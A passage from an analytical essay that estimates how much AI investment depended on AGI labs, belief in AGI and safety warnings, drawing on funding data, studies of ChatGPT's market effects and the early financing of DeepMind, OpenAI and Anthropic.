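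### Effects on other companies' spending

Imitation is the most obvious way for a lab to affect budgets other than its own. A search company that sees customers moving to a chatbot may build one to protect its revenue. That spending belongs in *p* because it depends on the lab, even if nobody at the search company believes in AGI.

Rivalry can also change how companies use the money they already have. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a study from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe. Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies increases total speed, because the companies shift resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number of competitors, they keep racing even though achieving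 AGI has a negative expected value. A new lab could therefore speed up its rivals without raising total spending, and none of the three variables would reflect this effect. The result is theoretical, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how large it was.

The labs and applied companies influenced each other through shared research and staff. Methods that a lab publishes can make another company's product profitable, and researchers who leave a lab take its methods with them. The labs also depended on research they had not paid for, such as Google's work on the Transformer. The formula has no term for AGI spending that exists only because of applied companies, so it can make influence look more one-sided than it was.

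Competition for scarce chips can reduce *p* or even make it negative. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises a forecast by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as implying that demand from AI systems will massively bid up the price of computers. Suppose a retailer would have bought 100 chips for $1 million, but the labs' purchases double the price and it buys 60 chips for $1.2 million. Measured in dollars, a sixth of the retailer's spending exists only because of the labs, so *p* is about 0.17. Measured in chips, *p* is about −0.67, because the retailer has 40 fewer chips. Rising salaries for researchers have the same effect. Some of the extra spending that the labs seem to cause at other companies may therefore pay for the same or fewer resources at higher prices.

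Executives at applied companies may also believe in AGI and spend more because of it, but their budgets are weak evidence of that belief. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) considers whether the more than $300 billion a year that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing in AI infrastructure amounts to a forecast of transformative AI. It treats the spending as somewhat informative because the companies are risking their own money. But a company may also spend because it would be disastrous for a competitor to reach transformative AI first, or because it has a lot of capital and few equally attractive uses for it. The biggest investors also tend to make the boldest predictions, so their spending can't independently confirm those predictions.

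When a company spends out of fear of a rival, it is hard to tell whether the spending reflects belief in AGI. An executive who thinks AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving soon may still pay to avoid being second, and that spending depends on a weak form of belief. But the budget could look identical from outside if the executive feared only that a rival would build a better search engine.

### Few researchers, but many of the believers

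Safety-minded people did a small part of the work that made AI more capable. Christiano said in *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer session, that even if he worked full-time to advance the field, he would be only a small part of the effort. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* extends the point to safety researchers in general, because they are few, they are not trying to speed things up, and each extra person working on the same problem adds less than the one before.

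One reply in the 2021 session was that headcount may be the wrong measure. If safety-minded people are broadly right about AI, they are right about some important things that most of the field has got wrong, and they may be able to contribute as much as a far larger group. A related argument rests on comparing them only with other believers in AGI. If 10,000 people worked on AI in the early 2010s, 200 of them took AGI seriously, and 60 of those 200 were also worried about safety, the worried group would make up 0.6 per cent of the field but 30 per cent of the believers. The 30 per cent is the figure that matters if only believers would start an AGI lab or join one before it had a product.

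The argument is stronger if helping to found a lab counts as work on AI capabilities, since a founder or early donor can affect a lot of later research without doing any of it. The argument weakens over time, because once thousands of researchers and investors take AGI seriously, one more worried recruit is a much smaller share of that group.

Ngo gives an example of one person's influence. DeepMind's leaders had concentrated on training AI in games and virtual worlds and paid little attention to OpenAI's early language models. Then Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and argued for building large language models. In 2020 he and a colleague began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, whom Ngo quotes, says Irving's arrival "tipped the balance". A move like this can redirect a large budget without changing any spending total. But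 OpenAI released GPT-3 in the same year, so DeepMind might well have changed course soon afterwards without Irving.

The usual reply is that commercial incentives would have funded equivalent advances. Businesses wanted models that followed instructions and did not embarrass them in front of customers, so they had reason to pay for better training methods whether or not anyone was worried about AGI. The origins of the main techniques partly support this reply. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* notes that neither the Transformer nor generative pre-training, in which a model first learns to predict large amounts of text, came from safety research. However, Alec Radford introduced generative pre-training at OpenAI, so its origin doesn't show that the advance could have happened without an AGI lab.

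The reply is also much more convincing for the later years. By 2023, companies could see that customers would pay for language models. In 2015 there was no such product, so a commercial funder would have needed another reason to support years of general research.

### From warnings to belief, and from belief to spending

The dependent share covers all spending that relies on AGI labs or belief in AGI, whatever produced the belief. The claim that warnings led to spending is narrower and requires two causal steps. First, warnings must have persuaded someone who would not otherwise have believed that AGI was achievable and important. Second, that belief must have led to spending that would not otherwise have happened. A person persuaded by a warning may never influence a budget, and an investor can put a billion dollars into an AGI lab without having read a warning, or after reading one that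 did not affect the decision.

For the first step, let *w* be the fraction of dependent spending that would not have happened if nobody had issued warnings. Warnings then account for *w* times the dependent share. If *w* were 0.2, they would account for 9.5 per cent of spending when the dependent share is 47.5 per cent, and about 2.4 per cent when it is 11.8 per cent. These figures are also illustrative. *w* could be high if warnings led to a few early decisions on which most later spending relied, or close to zero if the same people would have heard about AGI elsewhere and made the same decisions a year later.

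Hopeful stories about AGI also attract investment, and treating them as a product of warnings would inflate *w*. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes the promise of AGI as an investment vehicle. The promise can keep attracting money for much longer than ordinary hype because nobody can check it yet, and people with contradictory hopes can support it because AGI is so vaguely defined. An investor who expects AGI to cure diseases or earn enormous profits already has a reason to invest, and the idea that it might also kill everyone does not strengthen that reason.

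Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic forecasts of when AGI will arrive attract funding and talent, which may speed up development, and that pessimistic forecasts may slow it down. Someone who warns that AGI may come soon and destroy humanity is optimistic about its arrival but pessimistic about its consequences. The warning could therefore attract money by suggesting that AGI is near and discourage it by suggesting that AGI is dangerous. Promises and warnings about AGI both assume that it is possible and powerful, but this does not mean that the warnings caused the promises.

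Moore's law shows that a forecast can direct investment without anyone fearing the result. It began as Gordon Moore's observation about chips, and manufacturers then used it to plan their research and spending. Moore said it had become more or less self-fulfilling because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. AI companies could have planned around steady improvement in their models in the same way, without any influence from people worried about extinction.

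Warnings may also have kept money and people away from AGI. A donor might have refused to fund a lab, or a researcher might have turned down a job there. If warnings led to $3 billion of AI spending and prevented $1 billion, their effect was a net increase of $2 billion. Counting only the founders and investors they persuaded to build would miss the $1 billion, because spending that never happened does not appear in funding records.

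## Historical evidence on whether investors needed the AGI idea

Corporate investment in AI rose from $14.6 billion in 2013 to $79.6 billion in 2018, while very few organisations were trying to build AGI. OpenAI, the main independent AGI lab of those years, took in $97 million from 2016 to 2018, equal to 0.06 per cent of the $167 billion of corporate AI investment in the same period. Much of that investment went to companies in areas such as transport and business services, which could explain their value to investors without mentioning AGI.

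The labs therefore received almost none of the money directly, but their example could still have influenced investors. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee later described AlphaGo's victories as China's "Sputnik moment". Corporate AI investment had been growing by about a third each year, then grew by 59 per cent in 2017 and 48 per cent in 2018. AlphaGo may have contributed to this acceleration, but machine translation and speech recognition also improved greatly at about the same time, and yearly totals can't separate these causes. The match came too late to explain the growth from 2013 to 2015.

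### What Google and Facebook were buying

Three early decisions by large companies show motive more clearly. The first concerns DNNresearch, a company that Geoffrey Hinton set up in 2012 with Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, the students who had built AlexNet with him. It had no products and no staff besides its founders. According to *Genius Makers*, a history by the journalist Cade Metz, the founders auctioned it that December, and Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid. DeepMind, the only bidder founded to build AGI, soon dropped out because it had too little money. The founders stopped the auction at $44 million and chose Google while Baidu was still bidding.

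Google had an obvious use for the purchase. Within months it was using the same kind of network to let people search their own photos by what was in them. If Google had not bought the company, Baidu or Microsoft would almost certainly have paid a large sum for it.

Facebook gave similar reasons for founding its AI lab in 2013. Zuckerberg told investors that October that a new AI group would help make sense of everything people shared, and the company's chief technology officer mentioned choosing better posts for the news feed. Yann LeCun, whom Facebook hired to run the lab, wanted to do long-term research on machine intelligence, so some of the work aimed well beyond the news feed. But fear of AGI can hardly explain why Zuckerberg paid for it, since he publicly called Musk's warnings about AI "hysterical" in 2016.

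Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 is harder to explain by product needs. DeepMind had a talented staff and a program that had learned to play Atari games, but nothing to sell. It obtained a promise of an ethics board and a ban on military uses, which suggests that both sides took the prospect of powerful AI seriously. Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive, saw general AI and a better product as much the same thing. He had said in 2000 that artificial intelligence would be "the ultimate version of Google", because a perfect search engine would understand everything on the web.

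Belief in AGI therefore probably contributed to the DeepMind purchase, but Page was hopeful about AGI, and his belief predated most of the warnings. Facebook also tried to buy DeepMind, according to press reports. By late 2013 an AGI lab with good researchers could attract more than one corporate buyer. How DeepMind had survived until then is harder to explain.

### The investment boom after ChatGPT

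Total corporate investment in AI fell by 30 per cent in 2022 and by another 21 per cent in 2023, even though many accounts date the AI boom from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Only the last month of 2022 came after the release. Spending on generative AI and on Nvidia's chips followed a very different pattern.

| Year | Corporate AI investment | Private investment in generative AI | Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Capex of the five hyperscalers |
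|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $253 billion | About $4 billion | $15 billion | $155 billion |
| 2023 | $201 billion | About $29 billion | $48 billion | $150 billion |
| 2024 | $252 billion | $34 billion | $115 billion | $226 billion |

The 2022 and 2023 figures for generative AI come from growth rates in the 2025 AI Index. The capex figures, which include Oracle, are from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026).

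More than four fifths of the fall in corporate AI investment in 2023 came from acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings. Private investment in AI fell by only 8 per cent, while start-ups of all kinds were struggling to raise money. Reuters' *US startup funding drops 30% in 2023 despite AI frenzy* (2024) reports that total US start-up funding fell from $242.2 billion to $170.6 billion in 2023, and attributes the drop to higher interest rates and falling valuations.

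Private AI investment excluding generative AI fell from about $109 billion in 2022 to about $76 billion in 2023. This 30 per cent drop was almost exactly the same as the drop in US start-up funding as a whole. Investors seem to have treated most AI companies like any other technology company that year and made an exception for generative AI. The comparison is rough because the AI figures are worldwide while the start-up figures cover only the US, and because some companies may have started calling themselves generative AI companies only after ChatGPT made the term fashionable.

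Microsoft's deal to invest about $10 billion in OpenAI, announced in January 2023, also accounts for a large part of the jump in generative AI investment. It would make up about a third of that year's total if the AI Index counted it in full. The press had reported that the two companies were in advanced talks in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT therefore did not start the negotiations, though it may have made the deal larger or quicker.

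The wider boom in AI start-up funding came a year later. *AI startups had a blockbuster year in 2024* (Kim, 2025) reports Crunchbase figures showing that AI start-ups raised $55.6 billion in 2023, a third less than their 2021 record of $83 billion, and $101 billion in 2024. Funding for all start-ups rose by only $10 billion in 2024, so companies outside AI must have received about $35 billion less than the year before. Much of the additional AI money apparently came at the expense of other sectors, although some of the shift may be relabelling.

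AI's share of US venture funding grew even when the total shrank. It was below 10 per cent in about 2014 and about a third in 2023. In 2024 it reached 46.4 per cent of $209 billion, according to Hu's *AI startups drive VC funding resurgence, capturing record US investment in 2024*. Hu attributes investors' enthusiasm largely to ChatGPT.

Capital spending followed the same timetable. Wachter and Wachter describe it as essentially flat in 2022 and 2023, then up 51 per cent in 2024. One would expect a delay of about a year if ChatGPT prompted the increase, since data centres take time to plan and Nvidia could not meet demand in 2023. But hyperscalers were already expanding before ChatGPT. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows their spending rising from $97 billion in 2020 to $159 billion in 2022, partly because Amazon was building warehouses.

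### Studies of ChatGPT's effect

Comparing years can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of interest rates or anything else that changed at the same time. Economists have tried to isolate ChatGPT's effect by comparing companies it should have affected strongly with companies it should have affected less.

Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, studied 94,789 US start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021. They used the occupations of each start-up's staff just before ChatGPT's release to estimate the share of its tasks that generative AI could affect, which averaged about a third. They then compared more and less exposed start-ups before and after the release. More exposed start-ups became more likely to raise venture capital, an increase equal to 21 per cent of the earlier average. They also cut staff, and their sales per employee rose.

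Gupta and colleagues found no such boost in total spending on first investments in new companies. Venture firms that had focused on more exposed industries and states made 7 per cent more investments after the release, but the average initial investment was 12 per cent smaller. Together, these changes imply a total about 6 per cent lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The results best fit the explanation that AI made start-ups cheaper to run, which doesn't depend on investors expecting AGI. The comparison can't detect an effect that raised funding for every company equally, and averages over tens of thousands of small companies are weak evidence about the few enormous rounds that AGI labs raised.

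*AI as a Signal*, a master's thesis by Cogliati (2025), compares funding for AI start-ups after Google published the Transformer in 2017 with funding after ChatGPT's release. It uses difference-in-differences, which here means subtracting the change in funding for comparison companies from the change for AI start-ups. Cogliati finds no broad surge in funding after the Transformer but a strong one after ChatGPT, especially for more mature start-ups, and suggests that investors respond to technical progress once they can see what it means commercially.

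Hentschel (2024), a bachelor's thesis on Germany, finds that the average investment in an AI company fell by 22 per cent after ChatGPT's release, but the average investment in companies outside AI fell by the same percentage. A general fall in deal sizes would produce the same result. The finding is plausible, but a student thesis needs support from other work, and the downturn in venture capital makes the method difficult to apply.

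Share prices react faster than venture funding. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) ranked listed companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could do. A portfolio that bought shares in the most exposed companies and bet against the least exposed would have earned 5 per cent in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. A later version (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) reports the return as 0.44 per cent a day, which is roughly the same over ten trading days.

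Subtracting one group's returns from the other's removes most of the effect of general market news. The companies that gained were not necessarily AI developers, and the study separates the effect of a company's workforce from that of its products. Later data on hiring and profits support the idea that investors expected these companies to save on labour. Those savings would require a useful chatbot but not AGI, although investors who expected AGI might have bought the same shares.

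The largest price rises are harder to interpret. Nvidia's shares rose by 150 per cent and Meta's by 142 per cent in the months after ChatGPT's release, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Nvidia was selling many more chips. Meta was recovering from a long slump and cutting costs, so ChatGPT doesn't explain all of its gain.

### AGI or a product with users

The idea of AGI had been available to investors since before 2012, so it can't by itself explain why so much money arrived in 2023 and 2024. In late 2022, however, a general-purpose model gained a huge audience. Dowd (2023), in *It's been a tough year to raise VC*, notes that ChatGPT passed 100 million monthly users within two months, and that early-stage AI start-ups raised more money at higher valuations in the months that followed.

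Some investors gave the same explanation at the time. Fortune (2023) quotes Praveen Akkiraju of the investment firm Insight Partners describing "the web moment, the HTML moment, for generative AI". The internet had existed for years before easy-to-use browsers made it popular, and on this view ChatGPT did the same for language models. His comparison is with a successful consumer technology and doesn't involve superhuman machines, though he is only one investor, and investors have reasons to sound commercially minded in public.

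However, a successful product can also make people believe in AGI. Someone who had thought AGI was centuries away may have tried ChatGPT, changed their mind and invested in a lab because they now expected AGI sooner. The very large sums that went to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in 2024 are easier to explain if some investors thought this way, since those companies were losing money or had barely begun to sell anything.

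Wachter and Wachter's model indicates how optimistic the hyperscalers would have to be to justify their spending. It assumes that companies invest only as much as they expect to earn back. The five companies' estimated capex of $1.09 trillion for 2027 would then make sense if productivity in the AI sector jumped once, by a factor of about 2.7. That would add about 5 percentage points to total economic growth by 2030, a large effect but far from the model's "singularity" scenario, which involves further jumps. Spending in 2024 was about a fifth of the 2027 figure, so more modest expectations could have justified it. The model infers expectations from spending, so it doesn't show what executives actually believed.

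Government bonds are another place to look for belief in AGI, because their payments do not depend on any AI company's profits. In standard theory, people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in the future or to die in a catastrophe. Lenders then demand higher interest rates, so expecting either outcome from AGI should push bond yields up.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined bond yields around 30 model releases by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Andrews and Farboodi checked that a few releases did not account for the result, and compared the release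 dates with those of other economic events.

The fall in yields is the opposite of what the simplest theory predicts. Taken literally, Andrews and Farboodi's basic model implies that the average release lowered expected yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. They also discuss other explanations. For instance, AI might enrich wealthy households that save much of their income, and these households' demand for safe bonds would lower yields even as the economy grew faster. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds that yields fall after the release of closed models but rise after the release of open ones, which anyone can download. The effect on yields may therefore depend on who stands to profit from a model as well as on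 how capable it is.

These results suggest that by 2025 bond investors expected AI to have large economic effects. They are weak evidence of what drove AI spending through 2024, because the releases begin with ChatGPT, Andrews and Farboodi's definition of transformative AI covers any large and lasting effect on living standards, and most people who trade government bonds do not fund AI labs.

Before ChatGPT, general-purpose labs had no mass-market product for investors to judge. Microsoft committed $1 billion to OpenAI in 2019. In an internal email that June, Microsoft's chief technology officer worried that Google was years ahead in large-scale machine learning. Before then, the labs depended on a handful of individuals, whose support is much harder to explain without belief in AGI.

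### The first investors in DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met the investor Peter Thiel in 2010 through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's research institute (now MIRI) ran with Thiel's support. According to *Genius Makers*, Thiel's side then provided £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million. This is the best-documented link between people who warned about AGI and the founding of a lab.

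There is better evidence that warnings about AI helped DeepMind's founders meet Peter Thiel than that they motivated him to invest. Thiel had been funding Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute and knew the warnings, but he also liked to back unlikely technologies that might make a fortune. The founders did not need the warnings to believe in AGI. Shane Legg has traced his conviction to *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, an optimistic book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The warnings may have mattered mainly because they had brought together people, including a billionaire, who did not find AGI absurd.

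Most investors in 2010 thought general AI was a fantasy, so it was possible but unlikely that DeepMind would have found another early funder if Thiel had refused. Hassabis has recalled looking for someone crazy enough to fund an AGI company. Horizons Ventures, the fund of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, had no known connection to the safety movement, but it invested in DeepMind only after Thiel had. In 2012, the auction of DNNresearch showed that large companies would compete for a few deep-learning researchers. Without Thiel, DeepMind might have had to wait until about then for funding, or its founders might have taken jobs at Google.

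Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the clearest example of someone who invested because of a warning about AGI. He read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, became convinced that AGI could be catastrophic, and began funding safety research. He then invested in DeepMind, he has said, to stay close to the people building AI and argue for safety from the inside. DeepMind could have replaced his money more easily than Thiel's because it had other investors by then.

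Tallinn had a larger role at Anthropic, where he led the $124 million first round in 2021. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz also invested in that round. In 2022 FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, supplied about $500 million of Anthropic's $580 million second round, which was about 71 per cent of the $704 million raised in the two rounds combined. Bankman-Fried was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a charitable movement in which concern about AI is common.

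Commercial investors soon followed. Google bought a stake in Anthropic around the turn of 2023, and the venture firm Spark Capital led a $450 million round in May 2023. Language models were fashionable by then, so these investments don't show that anyone would have replaced FTX in April 2022. They do suggest that a smaller Anthropic would have needed to survive for only about a year before ordinary investors became interested. Bankman-Fried's concern about AI doesn't prove that it was why he invested, and he may also have expected a profit.

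### Why OpenAI's founders and donors paid

Elon Musk told a jury in April 2026 that OpenAI existed because Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for putting humans ahead of digital life. He testified that Page predicted in 2015 that AI would bring utopia, which led Musk to conclude that Page was not taking the danger seriously (Roytburg, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, 2026). Musk also argued that only keeping AI away from people who want to profit from it would stop it "killing us all", then acknowledged that his own company, xAI, is for-profit (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026).

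Musk's testimony is poor evidence on its own because he gave it eleven years after the events, while seeking more than $150 billion. The verdict doesn't help either, because the jury rejected his claims without ruling on their merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

Emails from the time are more reliable and support part of the story. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk a lab that would create "the first general AI" and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. The two men had also agreed to build AI more safely than the companies that Page, Sergey Brin and Zuckerberg controlled, according to court evidence described in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fear of AGI and fear of Google appear in the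 same messages. A founder who worried only about a Google monopoly might have written some of them, but would have been very unlikely to propose, as Altman did in November 2015, requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

Musk was also motivated by ambition. When the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a company in 2017, he demanded majority ownership and initial control, and OpenAI has published the registration of a for-profit corporation that he created that September. This weakens his claim that only a non-profit could be trusted with AI, but it doesn't show that his earlier fear was insincere, since someone who fears AGI may want to control it.

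OpenAI would probably still have started without Musk, but on a smaller scale. Altman had approached Musk, and could offer backing from Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran. The founders had considered announcing about $100 million until Musk insisted on $1 billion, to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. Musk gave at least $38 million, according to Roytburg. That would be about 29 per cent of the non-profit's revenue through 2021 if all of it passed through the charity's accounts.

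The emails also show that OpenAI's first researchers gave up higher pay. OpenAI offered its founding team salaries of $275,000 plus a small stake in Y Combinator's start-ups. One recruit had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's laboratory, and Apple was offering others $550,000 in cash. Those who accepted much less money presumably had another motive, most likely OpenAI's stated mission. The offers also show that Google, Facebook and Apple would have paid these researchers to work on AI anyway, so belief in AGI affected what they worked on more than whether anyone paid for their work.

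Companies were interested in OpenAI early as well. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million of computing, at list prices, for $10 million and help promoting Microsoft's cloud service. The discount was more than four times what OpenAI spent that year, and none of the terms depended on AGI. By March 2018 Altman was considering investments from four or five large companies. Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk, wrote to him that these companies seemed willing "just for access reasons". Her account is second-hand, and another email from the same winter suggests that the prospect of AGI did attract investors. In it, Greg Brockman reported that he and Sutskever could convince "reputable people" that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people had a very large appetite for investing.

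Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Moskovitz funds, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years from 2017. The grant came directly from concern about AGI, and its motive is unusually well documented. Open Philanthropy wanted a seat on OpenAI's board and a say in its approach to safety and governance, and didn't think giving OpenAI more money was valuable in itself.

The grant mattered more than that reasoning suggests, because it equals 23 per cent of the charity's revenue from 2016 to 2021. Musk and Open Philanthropy together may have provided about half. OpenAI had only about two weeks' expenses in reserve at the end of 2018, so it would have struggled if it had lost $10 million a year. Other donors might have replaced the money. In September 2017, Altman thought there was a definite path to tens of millions of dollars in donations, though he was unsure about more. Microsoft invested in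 2019, so at most the grant kept OpenAI growing for a year or two until corporate money arrived.

### The forum debate

Members of the safety movement have argued about these cases. A 2023 forum post, *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, lists Tallinn's and Musk's early investments in DeepMind, Open Philanthropy's grant and the investments in Anthropic, and asks what would have happened without them. It also lists indirect help, such as career advice that sent people to the labs and a 2015 Future of Life Institute conference that Musk attended before co-founding OpenAI.

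The list of payments is useful because readers can check each one. The indirect help is much weaker evidence, since the post doesn't show how much difference any of it made. Musk was worried about AI months before the conference. In August 2014 he publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. This makes it less likely that the conference led to OpenAI, and more likely that Bostrom's warning did.

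One objection to this kind of list is that Musk was not acting for the safety community, so its members didn't create OpenAI. A commenter who first held this view partly abandoned it. Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and its co-founder Max Tegmark presented OpenAI's creation as good news in a 2017 book. But Tegmark's later approval doesn't make Musk the community's representative, and some safety-minded people objected immediately. In January 2016 Musk received an email warning that OpenAI's plan to share its work could make AI more dangerous. Sutskever replied that OpenAI could share less as it came closer to building AI, and the founders carried on.

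The objection that Musk was not an agent of the safety community also bears on blame rather than on spending. If Bostrom's warning convinced Musk, and Musk's money then helped start OpenAI, the warning contributed to that spending whether or not anybody in the community asked him to act.

The same commenter's stronger argument is that a rival to DeepMind would have appeared anyway, because markets usually produce competitors and billionaires could have heard a different pitch. The corporate bidding for DNNresearch and DeepMind supports this for deep learning in general, but there is less evidence that any of those bidders would have paid a separate organisation to build ever-larger general models before 2019.

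In the forum exchange about Open Philanthropy's grant, one participant guessed that people with safety motives who worked at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, and that the grant money had a tiny effect by comparison. The participant gave no calculation, so the estimate shows only what an informed person thought possible. Still, a grant can also encourage people to work at the lab that receives it, and funding records omit that effect.

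The imagined history in which nobody takes AGI seriously is not evidence, as its author says. In it, language models spread through offices in 2025, and companies start putting billions of dollars into larger ones only around 2027. If those dates were right, the AGI idea would explain much of the general-purpose spending before 2025 but little of why the technology eventually arrived. Some of the scenario's assumptions have historical support. For instance, the Transformer comes out of work on translation, as it did at Google.

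The story can't isolate the effect of warnings, however, because it removes the hopes along with the fears. Without the warnings but with the hopes, Page would still have wanted the ultimate search engine and Legg would still have read Kurzweil. Musk might have had no reason to fund OpenAI. DeepMind's founders would still have wanted to build AGI, but they would have had to raise their first £2 million without the conference where they met Thiel.
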